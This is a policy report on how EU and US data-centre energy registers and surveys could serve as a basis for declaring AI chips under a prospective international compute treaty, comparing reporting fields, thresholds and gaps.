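# Data-centre energy reporting as a basis for AI compute declarations under a treaty

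## What a treaty compute declaration would have to contain

A compute declaration is a formal statement that a state would make under a treaty about the AI computing equipment on its territory or under its control. "Compute" means both the processing power used to train and run AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Private companies run much of that hardware, so a state would have to base its declaration on their reports. The hardware is mostly in data centres, which are buildings or parts of buildings that mainly house computers. Data centres use so much electricity that several governments already require energy reports from them, or plan to. The European Union runs the largest scheme, a database for sites whose computing equipment has a rated demand of at least 500 kW. An official preparing a compute declaration would therefore find that another part of government already keeps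 a list of data centres, though its usefulness would depend on what the treaty required states to declare.

No treaty of this kind is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation as of April 2026, and diplomacy since then has produced no duty to declare anything. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

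The nearest precedent is a domestic one, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It imposed reporting duties on cloud companies that hosted very large groups of chips, defined as those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and connected by network links faster than 100 Gbit/s. A later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes this as proof that governments can administer such reporting. That seems a little too strong, since the rule lasted only fifteen months, and Ansari concedes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company were determined to mislead.

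### Why the proposals focus on chips

Most proposals for an AI treaty would regulate chips rather than data, algorithms or finished models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives the usual reasons. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing resources, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Equipment on that scale fills large buildings, which makes it easier to find than a dataset. Governments can also withhold chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can measure a chip's performance in operations per second. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a treaty would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

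The case weakens if dangerous models come to need less compute, or if developers can spread training across many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year, so that a model needing 10,000 top-end chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at training one model across distant sites, in which case twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000. For these reasons, the stricter proposals cover quite small installations. This makes energy registers harder to reuse, because governments designed them for large electricity users.

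### Declaring and verifying

A declaration is only a claim, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported, and divides the checking into confirming that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Some methods, such as satellite imagery, need no help from the state being checked, but inspections do.

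A compute declaration is useful even if rivals do not believe it, because inspectors need a declared figure to compare with their own count, and the comparison can expose a false declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The paper predicts that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips, but it still treats mandatory reporting as a foundation of the scheme.

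The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, though it looked only for large, visible facilities and a more thorough search would find more. Outsiders can thus identify the owners of most chips much more easily than the chips' locations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under a treaty's control through declarations at entry, with detection work aimed at whatever remains hidden.

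Scher and colleagues collect several precedents from arms control. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other inventories of their capital ships and tonnage. The START I treaty of 1991 included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons. But battleships and missiles belonged to the governments that declared them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closer model, because it also covers private industry. The United States had to pass an implementing act in 1998 to bind its own companies.

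### The basic terms

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to run AI calculations efficiently, such as Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", but acknowledge that no clear line separates them from other advanced chips and that an annex would need a more precise definition. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria of US export controls, which are total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres.

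Since chips differ in speed, counting them one by one tells a treaty body little. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. Scher and colleagues fix it at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They also express it in the measure that export controls use, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the inputs)

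An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, each counted as two operations, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. To convert a mixed collection of chips to H100-equivalents, one multiplies the number of each model by its TPP, adds the results and divides by 15,840. Forty chips with a TPP of 7,920 each come to 20 H100-equivalents.

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips connected closely enough to work on one task. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, servers or sites, and its speed limits how well many chips can work together. A thousand chips that can train a large model together over fast links may be useful only for running existing models if the links are slow.

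In energy reporting, installed IT power is the summed nominal power demand, in kilowatts, of a data centre's servers, storage and network equipment. IT energy is the energy that equipment uses in a year, in kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by its IT energy. If a site has 1,000 kW of installed IT power and its IT equipment draws 60% of that all year, its IT energy is 1,000 kW × 0.6 × 8,760 hours, or about 5.3 million kWh. With a PUE of 1.3, the whole site uses about 6.8 million kWh.

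Those figures may come from two different companies. The facility operator runs the building, the power supply and the cooling, and sometimes the servers as well. The compute operator controls the AI chips and decides what runs on them. In colocation, customers install and manage their own servers in someone else's data centre, so the compute operator is a tenant of the facility operator. The facility operator sees the electricity bill but may know little about what the tenant's servers are doing.

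### What the proposals would have states declare

Scher and Thiergart describe two registers. In the chip registry, owners of AI chips or data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, and would record the new owner and location for every sale. The data-centre registry would cover buildings that hold no AI chips but could hold them later. One possible threshold they raise for this registry is a power draw of more than 1 MW, which they equate with about 1,000 H100s. This threshold concerns which buildings to register, not how many AI chips a company may hold before it has to register them.

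The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. Its central term is the "covered chip cluster", any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to work together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to bring all such clusters into declared, monitored facilities and file a register of them with a new international technical body. The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers (where available) and interconnects. States would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, at home or abroad. Broken chips would count as working ones until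 the technical body had certified their destruction.

The threshold of sixteen H100s is very low. The authors derive it from their limits on training, which would subject runs above 10²² operations to monitoring and ban those above 10²⁴. They calculate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. They assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it again. The arithmetic is correct, since the cluster would perform 16 × 990 trillion operations per second and need about 630,000 seconds to perform 10²². Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident. Enforcement is the weak point, as the authors acknowledge. They think authorities could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

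Other proposals set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them and list the processing speeds at which licensing or monitoring would begin. At 990 trillion operations per second for each H100, the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, equals about 100 H100s, and the 10¹⁸ in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* equals about 1,000. The threshold in the revoked American order equals about 100,000. The proposals agree much more on having a chip location registry than on the threshold. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, seven of the eight include one. The exception is a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", but Ansari lists chip registries among its measures, so all eight may include one.

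### The fields a declaration needs

Combining the 2024 registry with the 2025 draft treaty gives seven fields for a declaration. Neither has a form that an official could copy as is.

| Field | Chip registry (2024) | Draft treaty register (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Site location | Yes | Yes |
| Facility operator | Only where it registers the chips | Not listed |
| Compute operator | Owner of the chips | Not listed |
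| Chip models and counts | Chips owned | Type, quantity, serial numbers |
| Interconnects | Not listed | Yes |
| Total computing power | Not listed | Not listed, though the threshold depends on it |
| Dates of change | Update at each sale | Update every 90 days; 14 days' notice of transfers |

A declaration would first have to give each data centre's location, because every physical check depends on it. Inspectors have to get to the building, and analysts have to identify it in satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest that a verification team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which requires a street address or coordinates rather than just the name of a region.

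The draft treaty's omission of any operator is odd at first sight. Its authors leave chips in private ownership and rely on inspectors inside the buildings, so perhaps they saw no need for names. A national authority would need them all the same. The facility operator can open the doors and produce the electricity records. The compute operator is the party that a rule on training actually binds, and knowing its identity is the only way to add up chips across sites. If one company rents space in twenty buildings owned by twenty landlords, a register without compute operators shows twenty modest installations and no large one. (The 2024 registry asks for the owner, which is close but not the same, since an owner can lease the chips to someone else.)

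Chip models and counts are the core of the declaration and the part an inspector can test most directly. Scher and Thiergart envisage visits to confirm that a random sample of the listed chips is present. This works only if the declaration identifies individual chips or at least gives an exact number of each model. Serial numbers also make it harder to show inspectors the same chips at two sites.

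Interconnects determine which chips form a cluster and what the cluster can do. Scher and Thiergart discuss a possible rule under which 128 chips would have fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. The outside links could carry a model's answers but would be too slow for the chips to take part in a larger training run. A register that recorded only the 128 chips would have the same entry if their links were unrestricted.

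Total computing power is worth declaring even though anyone with the hardware models and counts can calculate it. Treaty thresholds use this quantity, so the total shows whether a site falls under the treaty. A state might also agree to disclose a total while refusing to itemise its hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or capacity can leak strategically sensitive information, so a first agreement may well have to settle for totals.

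Finally, the declaration would have to give a date for every arrival, departure and sale of chips. Chips are portable and owners resell them, so a list that was accurate in January may be wrong by June. If an inspector finds 900 chips where an undated register shows 1,000, the operator can always say that the missing 100 left last week. Dated entries would let the inspector ask for the record of those chips.

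### Why energy registers look like a natural start

A government with 120 days to fill in these fields would do better to start from an existing energy-reporting regime, which already provides a law obliging data centres to answer (or, in some countries, an established official survey), a familiar form, a contact at each company and a list of sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could set up either of their registries in under a year, but they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their own assumptions very optimistic. If political will were weaker, an existing register would be more useful. Their data-centre registry, with its suggested cut-off in megawatts, already resembles an energy register in outline. Scher and colleagues add that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other sources of intelligence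 and so easier to share with other states. They also outline a gradual route to their treaty, in which the United States and China would begin with limited declarations and move on to confidential annual disclosures, including the locations and capacities of data centres. An energy ministry may already hold much of the information needed for these early steps.

The first obstacle to basing a full declaration on energy reporting is the small size of some clusters that the draft treaty covers. Sixteen H100s, at 700 W each, draw only about 11 kW, so a covered cluster could be in a building that no energy register has ever listed.

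## What the European Union's data-centre database records

The European database covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, roughly 45 times the draw of sixteen H100s. The EU created it to rate the sustainability of data centres, and its form has no entry for AI chips. But each return includes the names of the site's owner and operator, a rough location and the amount of power the equipment needs. A compute declaration would use the names and location directly, and the power figure gives an upper limit on how many chips the site can be running.

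Under Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/1791, each member state must require the owners and operators of data centres to publish specified information about the centres' energy performance, except what trade-secret or confidentiality law protects. The article also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to run a database that the public can consult in aggregated form. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the detailed rules, including the reporting threshold, and applies directly in every member state.

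### The path of one return

The regulation puts the duty to report on the data-centre operator, and it distinguishes three kinds of operator. An enterprise operator runs a data centre purely for its own company's IT. A co-hosting operator provides the building and the servers, and customers run their own applications on those servers. A colocation operator provides only the building and its services. Suppose a colocation company's building holds 1,000 kW of ordinary servers at the start of 2026, and on 1 July a tenant installs AI servers with a nominal demand of another 2,000 kW. The tenant has no duty to report anything, because the colocation company is the operator.

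A company files a separate return for each location, even when its sites are in the same country. On a campus that houses several data centres, the operator of each one files separately. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would treat all the AI chips in one place as a single cluster, so an official might have to combine several entries under different names to cover one campus.

The return for 2026 is due by 15 May 2027. The first round closed on 15 September 2024, and the deadline has been 15 May ever since. If the member state has its own reporting scheme, the company files there and the data goes on to the European database. Otherwise the company enters the figures directly into the European database, through a common web interface or an automated connection. A treaty official should probably start with the European Commission's published list of national contact points.

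By the deadline, the tenant's AI servers have been in the building for more than ten months, and the return also understates their power. When installed IT power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. If the average is weighted by days, the return shows about 2,000 kW for a building that had 3,000 kW installed on 31 December. That is reasonable for energy policy, since the average matches the year's consumption, but a treaty body would want the December figure and would want it much sooner than the deadline.

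The Commission can read every return in the database, while a member state can read only those for sites on its territory. Both must keep the entries for individual sites confidential, which may limit what an energy ministry can pass to colleagues working on a treaty. The public can see totals for each country and for the Union, covering the number of reporting sites, their division into size bands, and their combined installed IT power, energy use and water use. Average efficiency ratios are also public, but they are broken down by type or size only where at least three sites fall into the category. This minimum does not apply to the totals, so on a literal reading the published total for a country with one reporting site would be that site's own figure.

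Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 created a national register of data centres with a threshold of 300 kW. The threshold refers to a site's non-redundant rated electrical connection, which is not quite the same quantity as installed IT power. Operators file with the national register, which supplies the European database. The German government can therefore list sites that the EU regulation does not oblige anyone to report, but even 300 kW is far above the draw of the smallest clusters that the draft treaty covers. The German example matters more as a precedent, because it shows that a member state can ask for more than the EU minimum and still use one form for both national and EU reporting.

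### Names and places

Every return gives the data centre's name and the names and contact details of its owner and operator. The operator also states which of the three types the site is, whether it is one structure or a group of structures, and the year and month it began providing services. Two further entries describe redundancy, meaning how much spare electrical and cooling equipment the site has in case something fails.

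The location entry is a Local Administrative Unit code, which identifies a municipality or its equivalent, with no street address or coordinates. The code is enough to find the building in a small town with one data centre, but in Frankfurt, which has dozens, an official would have to use the contact details to ask where it is. Treaty inspectors would need a more exact location.

The most serious gap in this part of the form is that it has no place for tenants' names. The regulation also allows colocation operators to collect figures from their customers through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so the company that files the return need not record which tenant supplied which number. This does no harm for an enterprise data centre, where one company operates both the facility and the compute. In a co-hosting centre, the operator manages the servers and should know what they are.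 But in the colocation building described above, the return does not name the company with 2,000 kW of AI servers.

### Power and energy

If an operator cannot determine the installed IT power, it may instead report the rated IT load, which is the most that the building's power and cooling systems can support. The operator must indicate which figure it is using. An official should check that entry before using the figure in calculations, because the operator of a half-empty building with 10 MW of capacity could report either 5 MW or 10 MW. The rated load would still suit Scher and Thiergart's data-centre registry, for which capacity matters more than the equipment currently installed.

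Operators measure the energy use they report, following fairly strict rules. They measure total energy where the supply enters the site, including fuel for cooling, and report energy from back-up generators separately. They measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that feed the computing equipment, or at another specified point if the site has none. They must keep a record of the measurement points and devices for at least ten years. An auditor could therefore reconstruct how an operator arrived at an old figure, which would not be possible from a declaration of chip numbers alone.

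An official can use these entries to calculate the equipment's average load. If the colocation building reports 10.5 million kWh of IT energy, dividing that by 2,000 kW and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of 60%. Because this figure covers the whole building for the whole year, the official cannot tell how much of the load came from the AI servers and how much from the ordinary servers installed before them.

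### Floor area, water and heat

Operators report the total floor area and the area of the computer rooms. Dividing installed IT power by the computer-room area gives a power density. AI servers need far more power per cabinet than ordinary servers, so a room with a very high power density is a reasonable place to start looking for them. Density is only a lead, because the average for a large hall can hide one dense corner.

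The many environmental entries that follow cover total and drinking water use, the amount of waste heat reused by others and its temperature, the cooling system's air temperature setting, and the types of refrigerant. They also cover the local climate, three sources of renewable energy, and any services the site provides to the electricity grid. Almost none of this is relevant to chips. At most, an unusually high waste-heat temperature might indicate liquid cooling, which many dense AI servers use.

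### Server capacity and data traffic

Two entries come closer to measuring computing power. Storage capacity is the total raw capacity of all disks and solid-state drives, in petabytes. Server capacity is the sum of the servers' scores on SERT, a standard benchmark for server efficiency. Operators can take the scores from manufacturers' declarations or from tables organised by processor part number. The benchmark measures ordinary processors but not the AI chips installed beside them, so an operator could report a modest score for a building full of H100s.

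These two entries also have incomplete coverage. Operators need to report only servers and storage devices installed since the regulation came into force in June 2024, and must estimate what share of the computer-room floor the figure covers. Colocation operators may extrapolate from 90% of the new equipment, measured by its power demand. For the first two reporting rounds, colocation operators that could not gather enough data from their tenants only had to state what share of the floor their figures represented.

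The capacity entries describe the equipment in place on 31 December, whereas installed IT power is an average over the year. Operators are therefore already used to taking stock of their servers on a fixed date, and a treaty's count of AI chips could follow the same rule.

In the last group of entries, operators report the bandwidth provisioned into and out of the computer room, in gigabytes per second averaged over the year, and the total data that passed each way, in exabytes. These figures help show whether the room could be part of a larger cluster elsewhere, though they don't cover the links between chips inside it. The draft treaty's threshold for links between servers is 25 Gbit/s, or about 3.1 gigabytes per second. If a room's entire outside bandwidth were below that level all year, its operator could not have linked it to another site above the threshold. A higher figure would not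 prove that such a link existed, because it includes every tenant's ordinary internet traffic.

The table compares the 2024 form with the seven fields of a treaty declaration.

| Declaration field | In the 2024 form | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Site location | Partial | Municipality code, without an address |
| Facility operator | Present | Name and contact details of owner and operator |
| Compute operator | Partial | Same as the operator at enterprise sites; no tenants' names at colocation sites |
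| Chip models and counts | Absent | None |
| Interconnects | Partial | Total bandwidth into and out of the computer room |
| Total computing power | Absent | A server score that leaves out AI chips |
| Dates of change | Partial | Month the site opened, then one return a year |

"Partial" overstates what the database records about interconnects and dates of change. The bandwidth entry can rule out some connections between sites but does not describe any cluster, and an annual return does not give any server's arrival date.

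### The 2026 amendment

In March 2026 the Commission published a draft amendment to these rules and invited comments for four weeks (European Commission, *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU*, 2026). The draft's articles are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), and its changes to the form are in *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). A revised draft followed on 2 July.

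The Commission adopted the regulation on 21 September 2026, according to *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), written for a technology industry association. The final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (European Commission, 2026), appeared the same day. Before the regulation could take effect, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to scrutinise it, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). That period ended in late November, unless either institution asked for more time. Under the draft's final article, the regulation takes effect on the twentieth day after publication in the EU's Official Journal, so an official can check there before relying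 on the new rules. Until they take effect, the 2024 form applies.

The main new feature is a public label for each data centre, similar to the energy labels on household appliances. The database will generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, grading each site from A to G on its PUE and on its water use. Under the March annexes, the label also shows the site's name, type, operator, location, size band and opening month. At present a foreign government can see only national totals. With the labels, it could list named sites and their operators across the EU without asking permission, and a treaty partner could compare that list with a state's declaration.

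The labels would provide little information about computing power. They give a size band instead of a figure in kilowatts, and the top band covers everything above 10 MW, so a 12 MW site and a 500 MW AI campus would have the same entry. The labels list the facility operator but not its tenants.

Some other changes would also make the database a better basis for a compute register. Operators of sites that are below 500 kW or not yet running could join voluntarily. For a planned site, the operator would enter "DESIGN" in place of an opening date and report the performance expected after two years of operation. That would give a treaty body early notice of new capacity, which the 2024 form cannot provide. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's briefing, predicts that the label will affect access to green finance and public contracts. Some developers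 would therefore have a reason to volunteer, but a company that wanted to hide a cluster would have a strong reason not to. The Commission consulted the German act while preparing the amendment but kept the compulsory threshold at 500 kW.

The March draft also adds a field for third-party certification, where the operator would name any scheme under which an outside body validates the site's monitoring and reporting procedures. Certification would be voluntary, so the gain is modest, but the field would show which returns an outsider had examined. The database would run logical checks on the figures as operators entered them. Member states would have to indicate by 15 August each year whether reporting on their territory was complete.

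Other changes would make the database less useful for a compute register. The draft deletes all the traffic entries, which are the only information on the form about data links. The European Commission explains that the label will not use them and that parts of the industry had difficulty supplying them. The draft also excuses operators who could not measure traffic in the first three reporting rounds, so the older figures may be incomplete. In the table above, interconnects would move from partial to absent.

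The location entry would also become less precise. Operators would give the code of a NUTS 3 region instead of a municipality code. NUTS 3 regions are EU statistical areas that typically have between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. Frankfurt is both a municipality and a NUTS 3 region, so nothing would change there, but a rural region can contain dozens of municipalities. The motive was probably convenience, since the draft has the database fill in local climate data automatically from the location code. An official with the operator's contact details could still ask for the address, but an analyst working from the public label and satellite images would have to search a much larger area.

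The 2024 regulation let colocation operators report incomplete server and storage data for only two reporting rounds. The March draft also removes this time limit, so the gap in the database's records of tenants' equipment would become permanent.

The draft also exempts data centres that serve only the defence and civil protection of a member state, wherever in the EU they are. Article 12(2) of the Directive already contains an exemption in almost the same words, which the 2024 regulation did not repeat. The exemption would leave a large gap in a compute register, since military clusters are among those that rival states would most want to count, but how far it would limit a treaty is a legal question.

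The July draft kept the defence exemption, the voluntary entry of small and planned sites, and the public label. Linklaters and Agence Europe's news report, *Sustainability of data centres*, both confirm this, and Agence Europe adds that all information outside the label would remain confidential. The evidence is weaker for the regional code, the certification field, the permanent colocation exception, the operator's name on the label and the deletion of the traffic entries. All five probably survived, because none of the main changes since March that Linklaters lists reverses them. But the list is not an exact comparison of the two drafts, since two of its changes, on fresh water and on energy for upgrading waste heat, were already in the March draft. An official should check all five points in the adopted text before designing a form around them.

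One change that Linklaters reports as new in July would require operators to measure IT energy for each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The return would presumably still contain a single total for the site, but the operator would have rack readings that could be used in later checks to distinguish a row of AI servers from the ordinary equipment next to it.

Neither draft adds an entry for AI chips. *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), by the data-centre research and advisory firm Uptime Institute, similarly faults the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of IT equipment. According to Linklaters, the July draft requires the Commission to review the scheme by 31 December 2028, three months earlier than the March draft did, and the Commission may consider adding performance indicators for computing equipment. Separate legislation on minimum performance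 standards may come sooner. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) announces a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, with a public consultation open until 14 December 2026. A government that wanted chip counts in the European form could ask for them in that consultation, but would probably have to justify them on energy grounds.

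## What national energy surveys and statistics record

The United States has more data centres than any other country, but its federal government has no equivalent of the European database. It is building a statistical survey instead, and the difference matters for a compute declaration. A register lists individual sites, and the authority that keeps it can act on each entry, for example by grading the building. A survey also collects answers from individual sites, but only to estimate totals and averages, and statisticians usually promise that nobody will use an answer against the company that gave it.

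Many surveys also leave out most sites. Suppose a country has 400 data centres of similar size and its statistics office surveys 100 of them. Multiplying their answers by four may give a fairly accurate national total, but a treaty official who obtained all 100 questionnaires would still know nothing about the other 300 sites. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, samples factories in this way. It expects 4,500 respondents for a new annual manufacturing survey and plans a smaller sample than before to reduce the work for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey*.

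A survey that covers every site avoids the sampling problem. But the agency still publishes only totals, and the law may stop it from passing individual answers to the officials who negotiate or enforce a treaty.

### How the United States estimates data-centre energy now

The usual American figures come from a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, that American data centres used about 176 TWh of electricity in 2023 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). That was 4.4% of national consumption, excluding cryptocurrency mining.

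The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), combines data on shipments of IT equipment to data centres with a model of each device's annual electricity use and simulations of the cooling systems. It projects that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, with a range across scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%.

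A treaty official would want to run this calculation backwards, estimating the number of chips from electricity use. The modellers begin with equipment, so they have some idea of how many machines American buyers are installing, and their shipment data might be a useful check on a declared national total. But the data describe the whole market, and nobody could use them to work out which building a server went to or who controls it.

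### The 2026 pilots

The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and launched three voluntary pilot surveys among them on 25 March. It used web questionnaires in the two states and in-person interviews in the Northern Virginia and DC area. It asked each company to report on the energy use of at least one data centre in the pilot region.

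In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren dated 9 April 2026, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey described the survey's topics, which included annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation, cooling, and the data centre's type, floor area, year of construction, PUE and "server metrics". To save companies work, the EIA would ask only some of the questions about each site, depending on the site's location.

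Companies could choose which site to report on, according to WIRED's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. The EIA did not tell WIRED whether it had set rules for the choice. A company with twenty sites might well pick the one with the tidiest records or the lowest PUE. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website citing a Texas newspaper, says that the 196 companies run 1,066 data centres in the three regions. If that is right, and every company answered for one site, the EIA would have data on 18% of those data centres.

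Many companies probably did not answer. The EIA ran the pilots under a general approval for testing questionnaires, which requires participation to be voluntary. EIA's *Supporting Statement for Generic Clearance for Questionnaire Testing and Research* (2025) reports on an earlier pilot under the same approval, in which the agency asked electricity and gas utilities about customers whose heating they had cut off. It received 201 complete and 16 partial answers, while 30 utilities refused and 415 did not respond. About a third therefore answered fully or partly.

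The Public Utility Commission of Texas surveyed data-centre operators about water, cooling and electricity demand. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of the companies replied. The 28 that replied accounted for 92 facilities, some of them unfinished. Brad Buckley, a member of the state legislature, said that bad data makes for a bad study.

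The EIA's pilots were meant to find out which questions companies could answer, so none of this makes them a failure. Abbey told Warren that the results would not be official statistics, though the EIA might use them in research papers. Scaling the results up into a national estimate would be a mistake, and treating them as the beginning of a register would be a bigger one.

### What "server metrics" might mean

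Server metrics are the pilot topic closest to the chip fields of a compute declaration. The EIA uses the term "server metrics" in both the March announcement and the April letter without defining it. The letter groups it with PUE as a measure of IT infrastructure, and neither document mentions AI chips.

The wording of the questions therefore matters. If the EIA asked for the number of servers, an operator would count an eight-chip H100 machine and a basic web server as one each. If it also asked for the servers' rated power, an official could at least pick out sites where the average machine draws several kilowatts, which is typical of AI servers and rare among ordinary ones. A question about how busy the servers are would help officials convert energy into computing work, but it would not identify the hardware. To fill in the chip field, they would need to ask for processor models.

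*Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require more detailed reporting that separates the energy used by IT equipment from that used for cooling and power delivery. It also wants operators to report the energy used for training AI models separately from the energy used for inference (running trained models). ARI's reasons concern energy, where researchers' estimates for one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours depending on the method. Separate figures for training and inference would also help a treaty body, since most of the proposed limits apply to training. Inspectors would need a way to check those figures, because the same chips can do both jobs and only the compute operator knows for certain which they did.

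### From the pilots to a national survey

In the letter, Abbey promised a second round of pilots in at least three more states, with both rounds complete by 30 September 2026, and then a mandatory national survey. On 27 November the EIA published its proposal for that survey, Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the form would cover every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. Each year from 2027, the EIA would collect figures for the previous year and publish them only in aggregate. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

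In its notice, the EIA did not list the questions or say whether companies would have to answer them. It probably still plans to require answers, since its supporting statement for the pilots cites a federal law that obliges businesses to report energy supply and consumption. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a letter in March 2026 that cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets the agency require data from major energy consumers. A voluntary form would be of little use for a compute declaration, given the response rates in Texas.

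The second omission makes it unclear how useful the survey is. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots either, so outsiders cannot tell which server questions worked. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours a year on the form, or about 8.7 hours each. The new manufacturing survey has about 60 questions and takes 1.9 hours, according to PolicyRisk. This suggests that the data-centre form is much longer or that its answers are harder to find.

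The American threshold is 1 MW of design capacity, while the European one is 500 kW of installed equipment. A new data centre designed for 3 MW, with 400 kW of servers installed, would be in the American survey but below the European threshold. An older one designed for 800 kW, with 600 kW installed, would have to report in Europe but not in the United States. The American test suits Scher and Thiergart's data-centre registry better, and it matches the 1 MW cut-off they suggest. Both thresholds are far too high to capture the smallest clusters the draft treaty covers.

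A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count as a reporting site, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the American plans. Counting the campus as one site would fit the draft treaty's definition of a cluster better than the separate returns that European operators file for one campus.

The expected total of 1,400 respondents seems low for the whole country if 196 companies run 1,066 data centres in three regions alone. Many of the 1,066 may be smaller than 1 MW, or the EIA may be counting a campus as one respondent. An official would have to settle this before using the survey as a site list.

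The comment period is also the obvious time to ask for chip counts. The EIA proposes to collect "energy-related physical and operational characteristics" of data centres, and the type and number of AI chips would fit that description fairly well because they largely determine how much power a site draws. As in the European consultation, the request would have to be justified on energy grounds, and the EIA could not promise to share the answers with a treaty body.

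### The cryptocurrency survey of 2024

The EIA has reason to move slowly. In January 2024 it began a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose warehouses of specialised computers use electricity on the scale of a data centre. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed form, take comments for 60 days, and then send it to the White House budget office, which must allow at least 30 more days for comment before approving it. The EIA used an emergency procedure to skip these steps, arguing that mining could strain the power grid that winter.

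Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued in February. According to Kearney's report for Reuters, they complained that the survey was rushed and invasive. Within days, a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA then settled, agreeing to abandon the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with ordinary public notice.

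The companies challenged the shortcut the EIA had taken to collect the information, and did not need to show that the government had no right to it. The EIA lost both the case and the data. A treaty body that had already used such figures in a national declaration would be in an awkward position, because the state could no longer produce the supporting records.

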